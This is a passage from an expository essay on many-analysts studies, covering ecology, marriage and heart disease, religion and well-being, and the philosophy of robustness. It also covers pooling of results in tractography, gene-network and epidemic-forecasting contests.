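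The highest and lowest blue tit results came from the same analyst, who used the same predictors for weight and for leg length. Both models included the number of chicks just after the experimenters had moved them and the number two weeks later. These two predictors are highly correlated (0.89), so the models could not separate their effects. One estimated effect was large and positive and the other was large and negative, and the signs were reversed between weight and leg length.

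The teams agreed more about the blue tits even though their estimates varied more. The average blue tit effect was far enough from zero that most estimates were negative, and 64 of 74 teams concluded that siblings reduce growth, 27 of them with reservations. The eucalyptus estimates were close to zero, so small differences between them changed their sign or significance. Agreement on a conclusion is therefore a poor guide to how much the estimates vary.

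Teams that agree on a correlation can still make very different predictions. Gould and colleagues asked teams to predict the number of seedlings on a plot with typical values for every variable. The predictions ranged from 0.04 to 44, even after the organisers discarded implausibly high ones.

The peer ratings did not predict how far a result fell from the average, and they may not have measured quality at all. At least three reviewers rated each analysis, but they agreed barely more than chance would produce (0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Dropping every analysis that any reviewer had called unpublishable reduced the eucalyptus spread from 0.52 to about 0.10, because it removed the main outlier. Keeping only teams with a self-rated expert raised the spread to 0.76.

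Gould and colleagues pooled the results with standard meta-analysis, although they knew it assumes each result comes from separate data. Counting the blue tit data only once widens the reported 95% interval from −0.41 to −0.29 to roughly −0.46 to −0.24, which barely affects the conclusion. The correction matters more for the eucalyptus. Without the outliers, the pooled effect is −0.03 and looks significant (p = 0.026). But one analysis of all 351 plots has a standard error of at least 0.054, and an average of analyses of the same plots can hardly be more precise. The corrected interval is about −0.14 to 0.08, which is compatible with no effect.

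Gould and colleagues used the standard method so they could compare their spread with that of ordinary meta-analyses, which combine separate studies. The median spread in 31 recent meta-analyses from ecology and evolution was 0.32, close to the 0.28 for blue tits. Analysts' choices alone can therefore produce about as much spread as ecologists often attribute to real variation in nature. The comparison depends on the dataset, since the eucalyptus spread was only about 0.10 without its outliers.

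### What five analysts can tell

A panel of five analysts is much more likely than a single reanalyst to show that a claim is fragile. If 30% of qualified analysts would reject a published conclusion, one reanalyst has a 30% chance of revealing the disagreement and a panel of five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). If only 10% would reject it, the chances are 10% and 41%.

A five-analyst panel is less useful for showing that a claim is solid. Even if 45% of analysts would disagree with a claim, all five members of a panel would support it 5% of the time, so unanimity doesn't rule out widespread disagreement. A well-supported claim can also easily fall short of unanimity. If one drew five of the 74 blue tit teams at random, there would be only a 47% chance that all five had concluded that siblings reduce growth, although 86% of the teams did.

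Unanimity is also weaker evidence if the analysts work alike. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*, a paper on the philosopher and the psychologist who developed the idea, explains that agreement between fallible methods supports a claim if the methods are diverse enough to have different biases. Five analysts who have read the same article and analyse the same data may have too much in common for their biases to differ.

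Five results also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the one calculated from them. Gould and colleagues settled on 12 analysts as the smallest panel needed to distinguish the spread from zero. However large the spread, the estimated variance divided by its standard error is √((n − 1)/2) for n results, which is 1.4 for 5 analysts and 2.3 for 12.

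An average needs fewer analysts. Pooling five results already removes 80% of the variance that comes from analysts' choices.

Aczel and colleagues did not pool their reanalyses, and they caution against "blanket rules" for aggregating results from different analytical approaches. Their caution is justified for their own data, because they left analysts free to decide how to test each claim. The five results for a claim may therefore estimate different quantities, and five are too few to reveal separate clusters. But the caution is less convincing as a general objection to averaging. When analysts do estimate the same quantity, the average of their five results is a better guess than the single published result, particularly if journals tend to select large effects.

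They recommend that independent analysts publish short reanalyses alongside important findings. The new *Journal of Robustness Reports* publishes such reanalyses in 500 words. Zloteanu (2026), in *What robustness is Robustness Reports reporting?*, strongly supports the format but was more uncertain after reading a set of the journal's papers. One report can expose a fragile claim, but if it agrees with the original, it is weak evidence that other analysts would too. If half of all analysts would reject a claim, a single reanalyst would still confirm it half the time.

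## Marriage and heart disease, religion and well-being: what agreement shows

Five analysts may agree by luck, but luck is a poor explanation when 16 or 120 teams agree. Even then, the teams may all be wrong in the same way. In two large studies the teams' results were similar, though in one of them only after the organisers had separated teams that answered different questions.

### Sixteen teams on marriage and heart disease

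For *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, Kowall and colleagues wrote to 28 professors of epidemiology, public health and medical statistics, offering co-authorship and 3,000 euros for a full analysis. Fourteen outside teams took part, and researchers at the organisers' institute in Essen added two more analyses. The data came from SHARE, a survey that has interviewed older people in 28 European countries and Israel every two years since 2004.

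The teams were asked whether marital status influences the incidence of heart disease and stroke, comparing people who had never married with married people who lived with their partner. The organisers chose "influence" to ask about a cause and "incidence" to ask about new cases. Studying new cases requires a longitudinal analysis, which starts with people who do not have the disease and follows them over time. Six of the 16 teams instead relied wholly or partly on cross-sectional data, counting everyone who had the disease at the time of an interview.

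| Type of analysis | Teams | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal, starting from the first survey round only | 3 | 1.12 and 1.31 |
| Longitudinal, adding people who joined later | 7 | 0.95 at the lowest |
| Wholly or partly cross-sectional | 6 | 0.72 and 1.02 |

The teams reported odds ratios, relative risks (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) and hazard ratios (the same comparison for the rate at which new cases occur). A ratio above 1 means more disease among people who never married. Kowall and colleagues expect the three measures to differ little here because fewer than 20% of people had the disease.

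One team then tested the effect of design by running three analyses that were otherwise identical. A cross-sectional analysis of 22,984 people gave a relative risk of 0.76 (interval 0.66 to 0.88). Leaving out the people with no later interview gave 0.76 again, so drop-out does not explain the low figure. Removing those who already had the disease and following the other 15,449 gave 1.10 (interval 0.97 to 1.26). The likely reason for the reversal is that never-married men are more likely than married men to die after a heart attack or stroke, so fewer of them are alive to report one to an interviewer.

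If all 16 teams had chosen the cross-sectional design, they would probably have agreed that people who never marry have healthier hearts. Their average would have been precise but wrong as an answer to a question about new cases.

The other choices mattered less. Combining five definitions of the disease with two ways of treating people whose marital status changed gave relative risks from 1.10 to 1.23. The 16 teams used 14 different sets of control variables. Two teams used none, two used only age and sex, and the largest set had 11 variables, including smoking, blood pressure and depression. Eight teams gave no reason for their choice. Three drew causal diagrams, which differed considerably, and one analyst followed gut feeling. When one team applied every set to the same 15,449 people with the same model, the relative risks ranged only from 1.10 to 1.16.

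That narrow range comes from changing one choice at a time. Estimates from the ten longitudinal analyses, which could differ in many choices at once, ranged from 0.95 to 1.31. Some of the extra spread comes from the different groups of people they followed.

### From 7 to 1 against an effect to 120,000 to 1 for it

Bartoš and colleagues pooled the results of the rerun, not the teams' own answers, because only the rerun had a common scale and estimand. Their single-dataset method, which counts the shared data once, gave a relative risk of 1.12 with an interval from 0.98 to 1.28. The p-value of 0.097 is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

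They also calculated a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The hypothesis of no effect is exact, since it puts the relative risk at 1. The hypothesis of an effect covers many values, so the analyst must state beforehand how probable each one is. This assumption is called the prior. Bartoš and colleagues used a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 2. For a prior with standard deviation ω and an estimate that lies z standard errors from no effect, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

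√(1 + ω²/se²) × exp(−½ × z² × ω²/(ω² + se²))

The interval implies a standard error of about 0.068 on the logarithmic scale and a z of about 1.7. The first factor is then 29 and the second is 0.25, and their product is about 7.4. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 7.29. The data are about seven times as probable if marriage makes no difference as if it has an effect of the assumed kind. Someone who started with even odds should now put the probability of no effect at 88%.

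Standard meta-analysis reverses this conclusion because it counts the same people 14 times, which divides the standard error by √14 and moves the estimate from 1.7 standard errors above no effect to more than 6. Bartoš and colleagues report that the data then appear 120,456 times as probable under an effect as under no effect. The pooled relative risk is almost the same in both calculations.

The 7-to-1 figure depends heavily on the prior. The table gives the result of the formula for two narrower priors as well.

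| Standard deviation of the prior | Range with about two thirds of the prior probability | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 to 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 to 1.2 | 0.9 |

A standard deviation of 2 is a convention for this type of data, meant to add about as much information as a single observation. It is an odd assumption for marriage, because it gives only a 16% probability to relative risks between 0.67 and 1.5. A review of 34 earlier studies, which Kowall and colleagues cite, found an odds ratio of 1.42 for unmarried compared with married people. With a prior that gives more weight to modest effects, the data favour neither hypothesis, since they are compatible with both no effect and a 25% increase in risk. Still, switching between the priors in the table changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 8, far less than the factor of nearly 880,000 that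 came from counting the data 14 times.

### 120 teams on religion and well-being

In the religion project, the teams' results agreed without any rerun. *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-Being* (2022), the project's main article, describes a new survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries. All but three of the 120 teams found a positive association with an interval that excluded zero, and the median standardised coefficient was 0.12.

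The survey's size explains much of the teams' agreement on significance. If the 10,535 people's responses were independent, the standard error would be about 0.01, and an estimate of 0.12 would be about 12 standard errors from zero. Accounting for the grouping by country increases the standard error, but a team would still have needed a much smaller estimate to lose significance. The teams agreed less on the project's other question, whether the link is stronger where people see religion as normal and desirable. Only 65% of them found a positive effect with an interval that excluded zero.

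The journal also published 17 commentaries by participating analysts. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Many-analysts religion project*, replied to them, and their reply lists several matters that the agreement did not settle:

- **Cause.** The question was whether religious people report higher well-being, which analysts could read as asking for a cause or for a bare association. One commentator showed that an analysis without causal assumptions can suggest that anxiety keeps people away from religious services, while a causal model of the same data suggests that attending services relieves anxiety.
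- **Which parts of well-being.** In follow-up analyses by 19 teams, religiosity was most strongly related to psychological well-being and hardly to physical well-being. Answers about pain and dependence on medical treatment went the other way.
- **Whether the measures are comparable.** One commentary bore out some teams' concern that the questions did not capture religiosity in the same way in every country.

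The organisers' choices may also explain some of the agreement. One group of commentators argued that asking for a single effect size had steered teams towards the broadest available measures. Another advised future organisers not to supply ready-made averages of the survey answers, as this project had, because such averages encourage analysts to treat ranked categories as continuous scores. Hoogeveen and colleagues accept that the setup may have promoted the use of overall scores, but reply that they left the research question broad on purpose, and that the result held whether teams used one survey question or many, and whether or not they allowed for differences between countries. That is good evidence of a positive association in the survey data, but not of what produces it.

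### When agreement is evidence

Sarafoglou and colleagues write that if a range of experts reach the same conclusion, one can be fairly confident that the effect is robust. But their agreement is evidence that the claim is true only to the extent that the analyses would probably have disagreed if it were false.

Suppose that each team has an 80% chance of finding a link if marriage affects the heart and a 20% chance if it does not. One positive result is then four times as probable if the claim is true. If the teams err independently, five positive results are 4⁵, or 1,024, times as probable. Now add a one-in-four chance that, if the claim is false, something the survey did not record creates a link that each team has an 80% chance of finding. For K positive results, the ratio becomes

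0.8ᴷ / (0.25 × 0.8ᴷ + 0.75 × 0.2ᴷ)

This is 2.3 for one team, 3.4 for two and 4.0 for five, and it cannot exceed 4. After a few teams, almost all the remaining doubt concerns the unrecorded factor, and adding more teams does not reduce that doubt.

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over which kinds of agreement are not subject to this limit. In *Robustness analysis*, an overview of the debate, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) describe the evidential value of agreement between models as contested.

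### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) starts with the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains moving about in water. Currents, evaporation or some sexual drive in the pollen might have caused the motion. Brown and later scientists tried other plants, other liquids and powdered minerals, and the motion continued each time. Einstein explained it in 1905 by the movement of the liquid's molecules, and the physicist Jean Perrin treated the variety of the experiments as strong support for this explanation.

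The pollen and dust experiments were not strictly independent. They shared the water, the lighting and the way of suspending the grains, so a fault in one makes a fault in the other more likely. In Schupbach's view, the dust was valuable because a sexual drive, one rival explanation for the pollen's motion, could not move dust.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sets out the formal conditions. The favoured hypothesis H and a rival must both explain the results so far, and must compete to explain them. H must lead one to expect that the next method will give the same result, the rival must lead one to expect that it will not, and the same result must then appear. Schupbach measures how well H explains a result E by

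(Pr(H|E) − Pr(H|not E)) / (Pr(H|E) + Pr(H|not E))

The score runs from −1 to 1. If H has a probability of 0.9 when E occurs and 0.1 when E does not, the score is 0.8. When a new result meets all the conditions, the probability of H must rise, though perhaps only slightly.

By this standard, some of the 14 control sets in the marriage study were useful. Those that included smoking showed that smoking, as SHARE measures it, does not explain the link between never marrying and heart disease. If it did, the relative risk should have fallen towards 1 in those sets, but every set gave at least 1.10.

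Poor health in early adulthood is harder to rule out as an explanation. It could make people both less likely to marry and more likely to have a heart attack decades later. If it doubled the risk of heart disease and affected 25% of the never-married and 12% of the married, the relative risk for the never-married would be 1.25/1.12, or about 1.12, even if marriage had no effect. This matches the pooled estimate. None of the 14 analyses adjusted for health in early adulthood. A few adjusted for chronic illness or self-rated health at the time of the survey, which is at best a partial substitute. All 14 would therefore have given much the same answer whether or not this explanation was true, so their agreement is not evidence against it.

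The organisers had also told the teams to leave out SHARE's third survey round, because it covers only childhood and adolescence. If that round records early illness or family circumstances, it may have been the best part of SHARE for testing such a rival explanation.

### Multiplying the evidence

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, ask when several pieces of evidence together support a hypothesis more than each does alone. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Two such ratios can be multiplied if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, meaning that in either case learning one does not change the probability of the other.

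Using different methods does not guarantee this. In their invented murder case, half the suspects come from the Californian town of La Jolla. The killer has blond hair and type A blood, and 60% of the La Jolla suspects have each trait, against 40% of the others. Each clue therefore favours La Jolla by 1.5 to 1, and multiplying the two ratios gives 2.25 to 1. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the others, so together the clues favour the other suspects by 2 to 1.

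A more common problem is a step that all the methods share. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using several kinds of microscope saw a new structure inside bacteria, which they called the mesosome. They had prepared their samples with a shared technique, which most scientists now think created the structure. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues used six kinds of test to argue that genes are made of DNA. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purified substance, which might have contained traces of protein. Their conclusion was right, but the objection was fair, because six tests of one sample could not rule out an impurity in it. Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption does no harm if it is almost certain. Two microscopes can safely both rely on the theory of light, for example.

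All the teams in the marriage study analyzed the same survey. If marriage has no effect but the sample happened to contain unusually many sick bachelors, then once one team estimates 1.12, the next team will almost certainly get a similar result. The second estimate's likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so it adds almost no evidence. The single-dataset method accounts for this sampling error, but not for bias from a variable that every team left out, such as early health.

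Every team also dropped people with missing answers, and none used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values so that the result reflects the uncertainty. Three teams reported that people often gave inconsistent answers about illness and marital status from one interview to the next. These problems might push the estimate up or down. When one team counted deaths from heart attacks as well as reported illness, the relative risk rose from 1.10 to 1.13, so teams that relied on survivors' reports may have understated the link. Separate groups have made the same errors as each other even in contests where the organisers knew the right answer.

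Schupbach disagrees with Stegenga and Menon about independence. He objects that if a hypothesis is false, some rival explanation may account for all the results, in which case they are not independent. Stegenga and Menon accept this, but they see independence as one valid way for evidence to add up, which applies only when no such rival exists. They also concede that researchers can rarely check whether this condition holds. Both accounts lead to the same conclusion about the marriage data, because an unmeasured common cause is such a rival. Schupbach's account is easier for an organiser to use, because it lets them ask which rival the next analysis could eliminate.

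### Many scales or one

In an earlier paper, *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) objects to treating theoretical models as if they were separate measuring instruments. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person on them almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because unrelated faults are very unlikely to produce the same number. The philosophers Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni argue that agreement between models with different simplifying assumptions supports the models' common conclusion. Harris replies that such models share their central assumptions, so learning that one model yields a result gives someone reason to expect it from the next, even if they already knew that the result is true of the world. By contrast, someone who knows their weight already expects any working scale to show it, so one scale's reading gives them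 no further reason to expect the same from another.

Kuorikoski and colleagues have an answer that applies to models built in entirely different ways. Biologists can represent predators and prey with equations for whole populations or with a simulation of individual animals, and the two approaches may share no simplifying assumptions. Harris agrees that this is the best case, but considers it rare and doubts that the two approaches are independent even then. If at most one of two descriptions of how predators catch prey can be adequate, the success of one is a reason to expect less of the other.

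Analyses of survey data are more like scale readings than theoretical models are, because real events produced the survey answers. But the 16 marriage teams all analyzed the same data, so they were like 16 people reading one scale. A second reader can catch a misreading, but adding readers won't reveal that the scale itself is ten pounds off. The teams also all assumed that the recorded variables were enough to make married and never-married people comparable. Unlike the theory of light, that assumption is doubtful, more so than any other the teams shared.

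Harris's 2025 paper illustrates the worst case with a detective who questions the people in a room. Either all of them saw the murder or none did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer whether or not they saw it. After the first answer, the others add no evidence. If early health explains the link between marriage and heart disease, the same is true of the results from the 14 control sets.

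She also describes a more favourable case, in which exactly one person in the room saw the murder, nobody knows which person it was, and the others are guessing independently. The more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is one of them. Agreement may therefore be valuable because it raises the chance that at least one adequate analysis gave that answer. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) defends agreement between idealised models on related grounds, arguing that false assumptions need not matter if the models together cover every possibility, which they sometimes do.

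The best case for the marriage study is that if any one of the 14 control sets is adequate, the relative risk is close to 1.1, subject to sampling error, and nobody has to know which set it is. A single team using one set could not have offered that assurance. Harris points out that the argument requires some idea of which analyses could be adequate and whether the collection includes them. Here, no analysis adjusts for variables that SHARE did not record or the organisers excluded. Running every combination of the recorded variables would not fill that gap.

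Harris also mentions the philosopher Aki Lehtinen's proposal that agreement can combine the separate support each model already has. That would help if the teams had used earlier research to justify their control sets, but only two groups referred to published papers.

Studies using new data would avoid the sampling error that the 16 teams shared, as the 34 studies in the earlier review partly did, but they could all be wrong in the same direction if none recorded health in early adulthood. A more informative test would be one that should give a different result if a rival explanation is true. For example, comparing siblings would hold much of their childhood constant, so a link that came from family background should shrink or disappear.

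## Contests with a known answer: nerve tracts, gene networks and epidemics

Nobody knows whether marriage affects the heart, so we can't tell which of the 16 teams came closest to the truth, or whether their average came closer still. The crowd-error identity guarantees only that an average does at least as well as its members on average. Organisers need a question with a known answer to test whether the average also matches the best member, and how often a crowd agrees on something false. In one contest the organisers simulated a brain scan, in another they hid the names of well-studied genes, and in epidemic forecasting they only have to wait a few weeks for the outcome.

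### Nerve tracts in a simulated brain

A diffusion scan measures how water moves in each voxel of the brain. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so analysts can estimate which way the fibres run at each point. Tractography software then draws lines by following the estimated directions from voxel to voxel. A bundle of similar lines is a candidate nerve tract joining two regions. The review *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain* describes the method as "inferential, not photographic".

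Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017), in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, ran a contest to reconstruct nerve tracts that the organisers already knew. A radiologist picked 25 major tracts out of a very detailed real scan. The organisers then simulated how a brain with only those tracts would appear on an ordinary hospital scanner, including noise, distortion and head movement. Twenty research groups from 12 countries submitted 96 reconstructions, each made with a different sequence of processing steps.

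The average submission contained 21 of the 25 tracts but covered only about a third of their volume. It also contained 88 tracts that did not exist. No submission had all 25, and each of the 69 submissions with at least 23 true tracts also had at least 37 false ones.

Many of the false tracts appeared in most submissions, so a majority vote would have kept them and removed only the less common ones. Of the 64 tracts that appeared in a majority of submissions, 23 were real and 41 were not. About 36% of the tracts in the pooled result would therefore have been real, compared with an average of about 23% for single submissions. The pooled result would also have included more of the real tracts than the average submission did.

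Chance can't explain why 41 false tracts appeared in a majority of submissions. The simulated brain had 1,250 possible false tracts, and the average submission contained 7% of them. If submissions had picked their false tracts at random, each tract would have appeared in about 7 of the 96, and there would have been practically no chance of even one reaching a majority. Requiring more than a majority would not have solved the problem, because a threshold high enough to exclude the most common false tracts would also have excluded some true ones. Some false tracts appeared in 81% to 95% of submissions, while the 23 true tracts with majority support appeared in at most slightly more than 90% on average.

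The false tracts recur because different tracts pass through the same narrow passages. If two tracts merge and later separate, the fibre directions inside the shared stretch do not show which exit belongs to which entrance. Two tracts have four ends, which make six possible pairs, two real and four false. Six tracts converge in one part of the simulated left temporal lobe, and their 12 ends make 66 possible pairs, of which 60 are false.

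Maier-Hein and colleagues tested whether poor data caused the errors by giving two tractography programs the true fibre directions, with no noise and at resolutions down to half a millimetre. The programs recovered much more of each tract's volume (76%), but still produced 102 false tracts on average and never fewer than 73. The error comes from inferring long connections from local directions, which all the groups did, so it is part of the shared error, b. Reducing it takes a different kind of information, such as anatomical knowledge from dissection. In the contest, submissions that groups had edited by hand to fit known anatomy extended less beyond the tracts' true borders, but they contained nearly four fewer true tracts.

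"False" here means absent from the simulated brain. Several of the popular false tracts resemble ones that anatomists have described or debated in real brains, and the organisers plan to add some of these to later versions. They also used tractography to build the simulation, which may have favoured similar methods. The contest therefore can't measure what share of the tracts in a real scan are false. It does show that more than 80% of expert submissions can agree on a tract that doesn't exist, a level of agreement that would look like strong evidence in a real scan.

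### Which genes control which

Pooling did much better in a contest that Marbach, Costello and colleagues organised as part of DREAM, a yearly series of biology challenges. They reported it in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (2012). A cell controls its genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. The teams received measurements of gene activity under many conditions and had to work out which factors control which genes.

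The four datasets came from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, baker's yeast, the infectious bacterium *S. aureus* and a simulated organism. The organisers disguised the genes and organisms so that nobody could look up the answers. For each dataset, a team submitted up to 100,000 pairs of a factor and a gene, ranked from most to least likely. The organisers gave higher scores to lists with more of the true pairs near the top. They knew the simulated network exactly, and had 2,066 well-established pairs for *E. coli* and a set of strongly supported pairs for yeast. Biologists had confirmed too few pairs in *S. aureus* to score those lists in the same way.

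The 29 teams and six standard programs made 35 methods, which the organisers sorted into families.

| Family | Methods | How they choose pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 8 | Predict a gene's activity from all the factors and keep the few that help most |
| Mutual information | 5 | Look for any statistical dependence between a factor and a gene |
| Correlation | 3 | Look for activity that rises and falls together |
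| Bayesian networks | 6 | Search for a whole network that fits the data well |
| Combinations | 5 | Merge several approaches within one team |
| Other | 8 | Various, including random forests (averages of many decision trees) |

The organisers pooled the lists by ordering the pairs by average rank. If three methods rank one pair 1st, 4th and 40th and another 10th, 11th and 12th, the averages are 15 and 11, so the second pair is placed higher. Ranks need no common scale, which avoids the sort of conversion that produced an odds ratio of 2.88 in the football study, but they don't show how strongly a method favoured one pair over the next.

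| Network | Best single methods | Place of the pooled list among the 35 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Two regression methods | 1st |
| *E. coli* | A random forest and a method based on analysis of variance | 3rd |
| Yeast | Two combinations | 6th |

The pooled list had by far the best overall score across the three networks. Marbach and colleagues describe it as consistently as good as the top individual methods or better, but that overstates its result on yeast, where it came sixth. Anyone who knew the best method for yeast would have done better using it alone. However, a different method won on each network, so a biologist with a little-studied organism has no way to tell in advance which one to choose.

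All the methods did much worse on yeast. They generally assume that the activity of a transcription factor's own gene correlates with the activity of the genes the factor controls. Marbach and colleagues found that this holds in *E. coli* but not in yeast, where more regulation happens after a gene is transcribed. The pooled list ranked respectably among the 35 lists, but all of them were poor.

### Mixing different kinds of method

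Marbach and colleagues also pooled random subsets of the lists. Combinations of five did better on average than single methods, and a combination of 20 ranked first or second when compared with its own members 98% of the time. *ComHub* later reused the submissions to look for the factors that control the most genes. Six methods were enough to reach 85% of the highest accuracy for *E. coli* and 90% for the simulated network.

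Three methods from different families did better together than three from the same family, because the families make different mistakes. If factor A controls factor B, and B controls gene C, then A and C rise and fall together, so methods that look at one pair at a time tend to add a direct link from A to C that does not exist. Regression and Bayesian networks are better at leaving it out, because A adds little to the prediction of C once B is in the model. But if A also controls C directly, they tend to miss that link, and the pairwise methods find it. Averaging the two kinds of method therefore cancels some of their errors, whereas two regression methods would make the same mistakes.

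Teams that had merged several methods themselves performed more consistently across networks than other teams, but not as well as the pooled list. Marbach and colleagues suspect that the methods within each team were too similar to one another. This is some evidence that a crowd does better than a single team's multiverse, at least when the team chooses methods it already likes.

Up to about a fifth of the pooled methods could be poor without noticeably lowering the score, because their mistakes were scattered and acted as noise. Adding good methods raised the score substantially.

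Checking predictions against known pairs cannot distinguish a new discovery from a mistake, so the organisers took 53 previously unreported pairs from the pooled *E. coli* list and tested them in the laboratory. They switched each factor on with a chemical and checked whether the predicted gene responded, and whether the response disappeared in bacteria without the factor. Of the 53 pairs, 23 passed, but the results varied greatly between factors. Ten of 12 predictions passed for a factor that controls the making of DNA building blocks, while none passed for one that responds to the sugar rhamnose. No experiment in the dataset had exposed the bacteria to rhamnose, so the data contained little information about that factor, however many teams analysed them.

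### Weekly forecasts of deaths

Anyone can check an epidemic forecast against the reported figures a few weeks later. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched a forecast hub for COVID-19, a shared store of predictions. Every week, teams used a common format to submit forecasts of the number of deaths in each state for each of the next four weeks. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, numbers below which the outcome should fall with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. The hub pooled the forecasts by taking the mean of each quantile, and from late July 2020 it used the median instead.

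The hub scored each forecast on its stated uncertainty as well as its central guess. The score for one interval is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 50% interval, the penalty is four times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. If the interval runs from 40 to 60 and 30 people die, the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. The full score is a weighted sum over all of a forecast's intervals, and lower is better. Evaluators usually divide it by the score of a simple baseline, which predicts that next week will be like last week.

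Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks, including the baseline and the pooled forecast. The pooled forecast had a relative score of 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline. Among the 26 other models, the best two scored 0.63 and 0.64, the median was about 0.89, and the worst scored 3.17. Pooling barely improved on the best model but was far better than a typical one, and nobody in April 2020 knew which model would be best.

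The pooled forecast gave the best prediction less often than any other model. It was a median, and when the outcome is unusual, a more extreme model will usually be closer. But it ranked in the better half of the models more than three quarters of the time, and it was the only one that beat the baseline in every location. It also had the most reliable intervals. Its 50% intervals contained the outcome 53% of the time and its 95% intervals 90% of the time, while most of the individual models were overconfident.

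Later evaluations also support pooling. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* describes the pooled influenza forecast as one of the most robust of that season. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that the health agency's pooled forecasts often performed about as well as the best combinations one could have picked afterwards.

### How many models, and how different

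In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) scored the possible combinations of models regularly submitted to the European COVID-19 hub, using a year of forecasts for five countries. Most of the gain in accuracy came from going from two models to four, after which accuracy levelled off or improved slowly. Larger pools also differed less from one another in accuracy, so the choice of models mattered less. With few exceptions, combinations of four or more models beat the baseline.

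Unlike the gene contest, this study found no clear benefit from diversity. Pools that mixed statistical models with mechanistic ones, which simulate how infection spreads, did about as well as pools of a single type. Pools whose members' predictions were numerically further apart did no better either. The comparison included few single-type pools, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Diversity may also help less here because epidemic models of different types mostly start from the same case counts and tend to be late in the same way when an epidemic turns, whereas the families in the gene contest made opposite mistakes. Labels such as "statistical" describe how a model was built, so models with different labels can still err in the same direction.

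### Median or mean

Forecasting hubs switched to the median because volunteers occasionally submit an extreme forecast, which pulls a mean much further than a median. The mean makes better use of the forecasts when none is extreme.

Both cases occurred when Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, re-pooled influenza forecasts for CDC. These forecasts predict weekly hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead. In 2022–23, weighted means of the national forecasts had between 2.3 and 3.6 times the error of the plain median and did worse than the baseline. In 2024–25, a weighted mean was the best method, with 20% less error than the plain median. Becker and colleagues found little difference between weighted means and the median in Europe. Using the median loses a little accuracy in most seasons but avoids large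 errors in a few.

### Learning weights from past scores

A hub knows how each team has done, so it can give better teams more weight. Frutos and colleagues compared the plain median with pools that did this, using a formula from the COVID-19 hub. If s is a model's relative score over the last few weeks, its weight is proportional to

exp(−θ × s)

With θ = 0, all the models count equally. With θ = 1, a model scoring 0.7 gets about 1.2 times the weight of one scoring 0.9, and with θ = 10 it gets 7.4 times the weight. Each week they chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous two, four or six weeks, and capped any one model's weight at 30%. Using each of these three periods with both medians and means gave six trained versions. The table shows each version's error divided by that of the plain median, so a figure below 1 means a smaller error.

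| Season and area | Best trained version | Its relative error | Relative error of the worst trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, national | Median, 4 or 6 weeks | 0.97 | 3.59 |
| 2023–24, national | Median, 6 weeks | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 2024–25, national | Mean, 2 weeks | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 2022–23, states | Median, 2 weeks | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 2023–24, states | Mean, 6 weeks | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 2024–25, states | Median or mean, 2 weeks | 0.96 | 1.04 |

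At least one of the six trained versions won every time, but an organiser would have had to choose one beforehand. After two seasons the obvious choice was the median with a six-week window, which had beaten the plain median both nationally and in the states in both years. In the third season it lost to the plain median by 8% nationally and 1% in the states. That season had several peaks, and Frutos and colleagues suggest that a long window was too slow to shift weight to the models that were following the changes. They recommend keeping the plain median until one trained version wins consistently.

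Results for COVID-19 forecasts are similarly mixed. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022), cited by Frutos and colleagues, reports that training improved forecasts of deaths, for which the same models stayed good, but made forecasts of cases less accurate, for which the best models kept changing. In Europe, Becker and colleagues pooled only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. This made almost no difference on average, and for deaths it hurt more often than it helped.

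A few weeks of scores don't reliably show which model is better. Suppose one model's error is 10% lower than another's on average, but the weekly difference between them varies with a standard deviation of 30%. After four weeks the average difference has a standard error of 15%, and the worse model will be ahead about a quarter of the time. After 36 weeks the standard error is 5% and the worse model leads only 2% of the time, but by then the influenza season is over. These figures are optimistic, because errors in neighbouring weeks are similar, so four weeks provide less information than four independent tests. The teams also change from year to year, so training starts again each season.

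The optimal weights for brain maps failed for a different reason. They rewarded maps for being unlike the others. A hub weights models by their accuracy, so a model that is consistently wrong loses influence. But the weights can't keep up when the models' relative accuracy changes faster than anyone can measure it.

### When the epidemic turns

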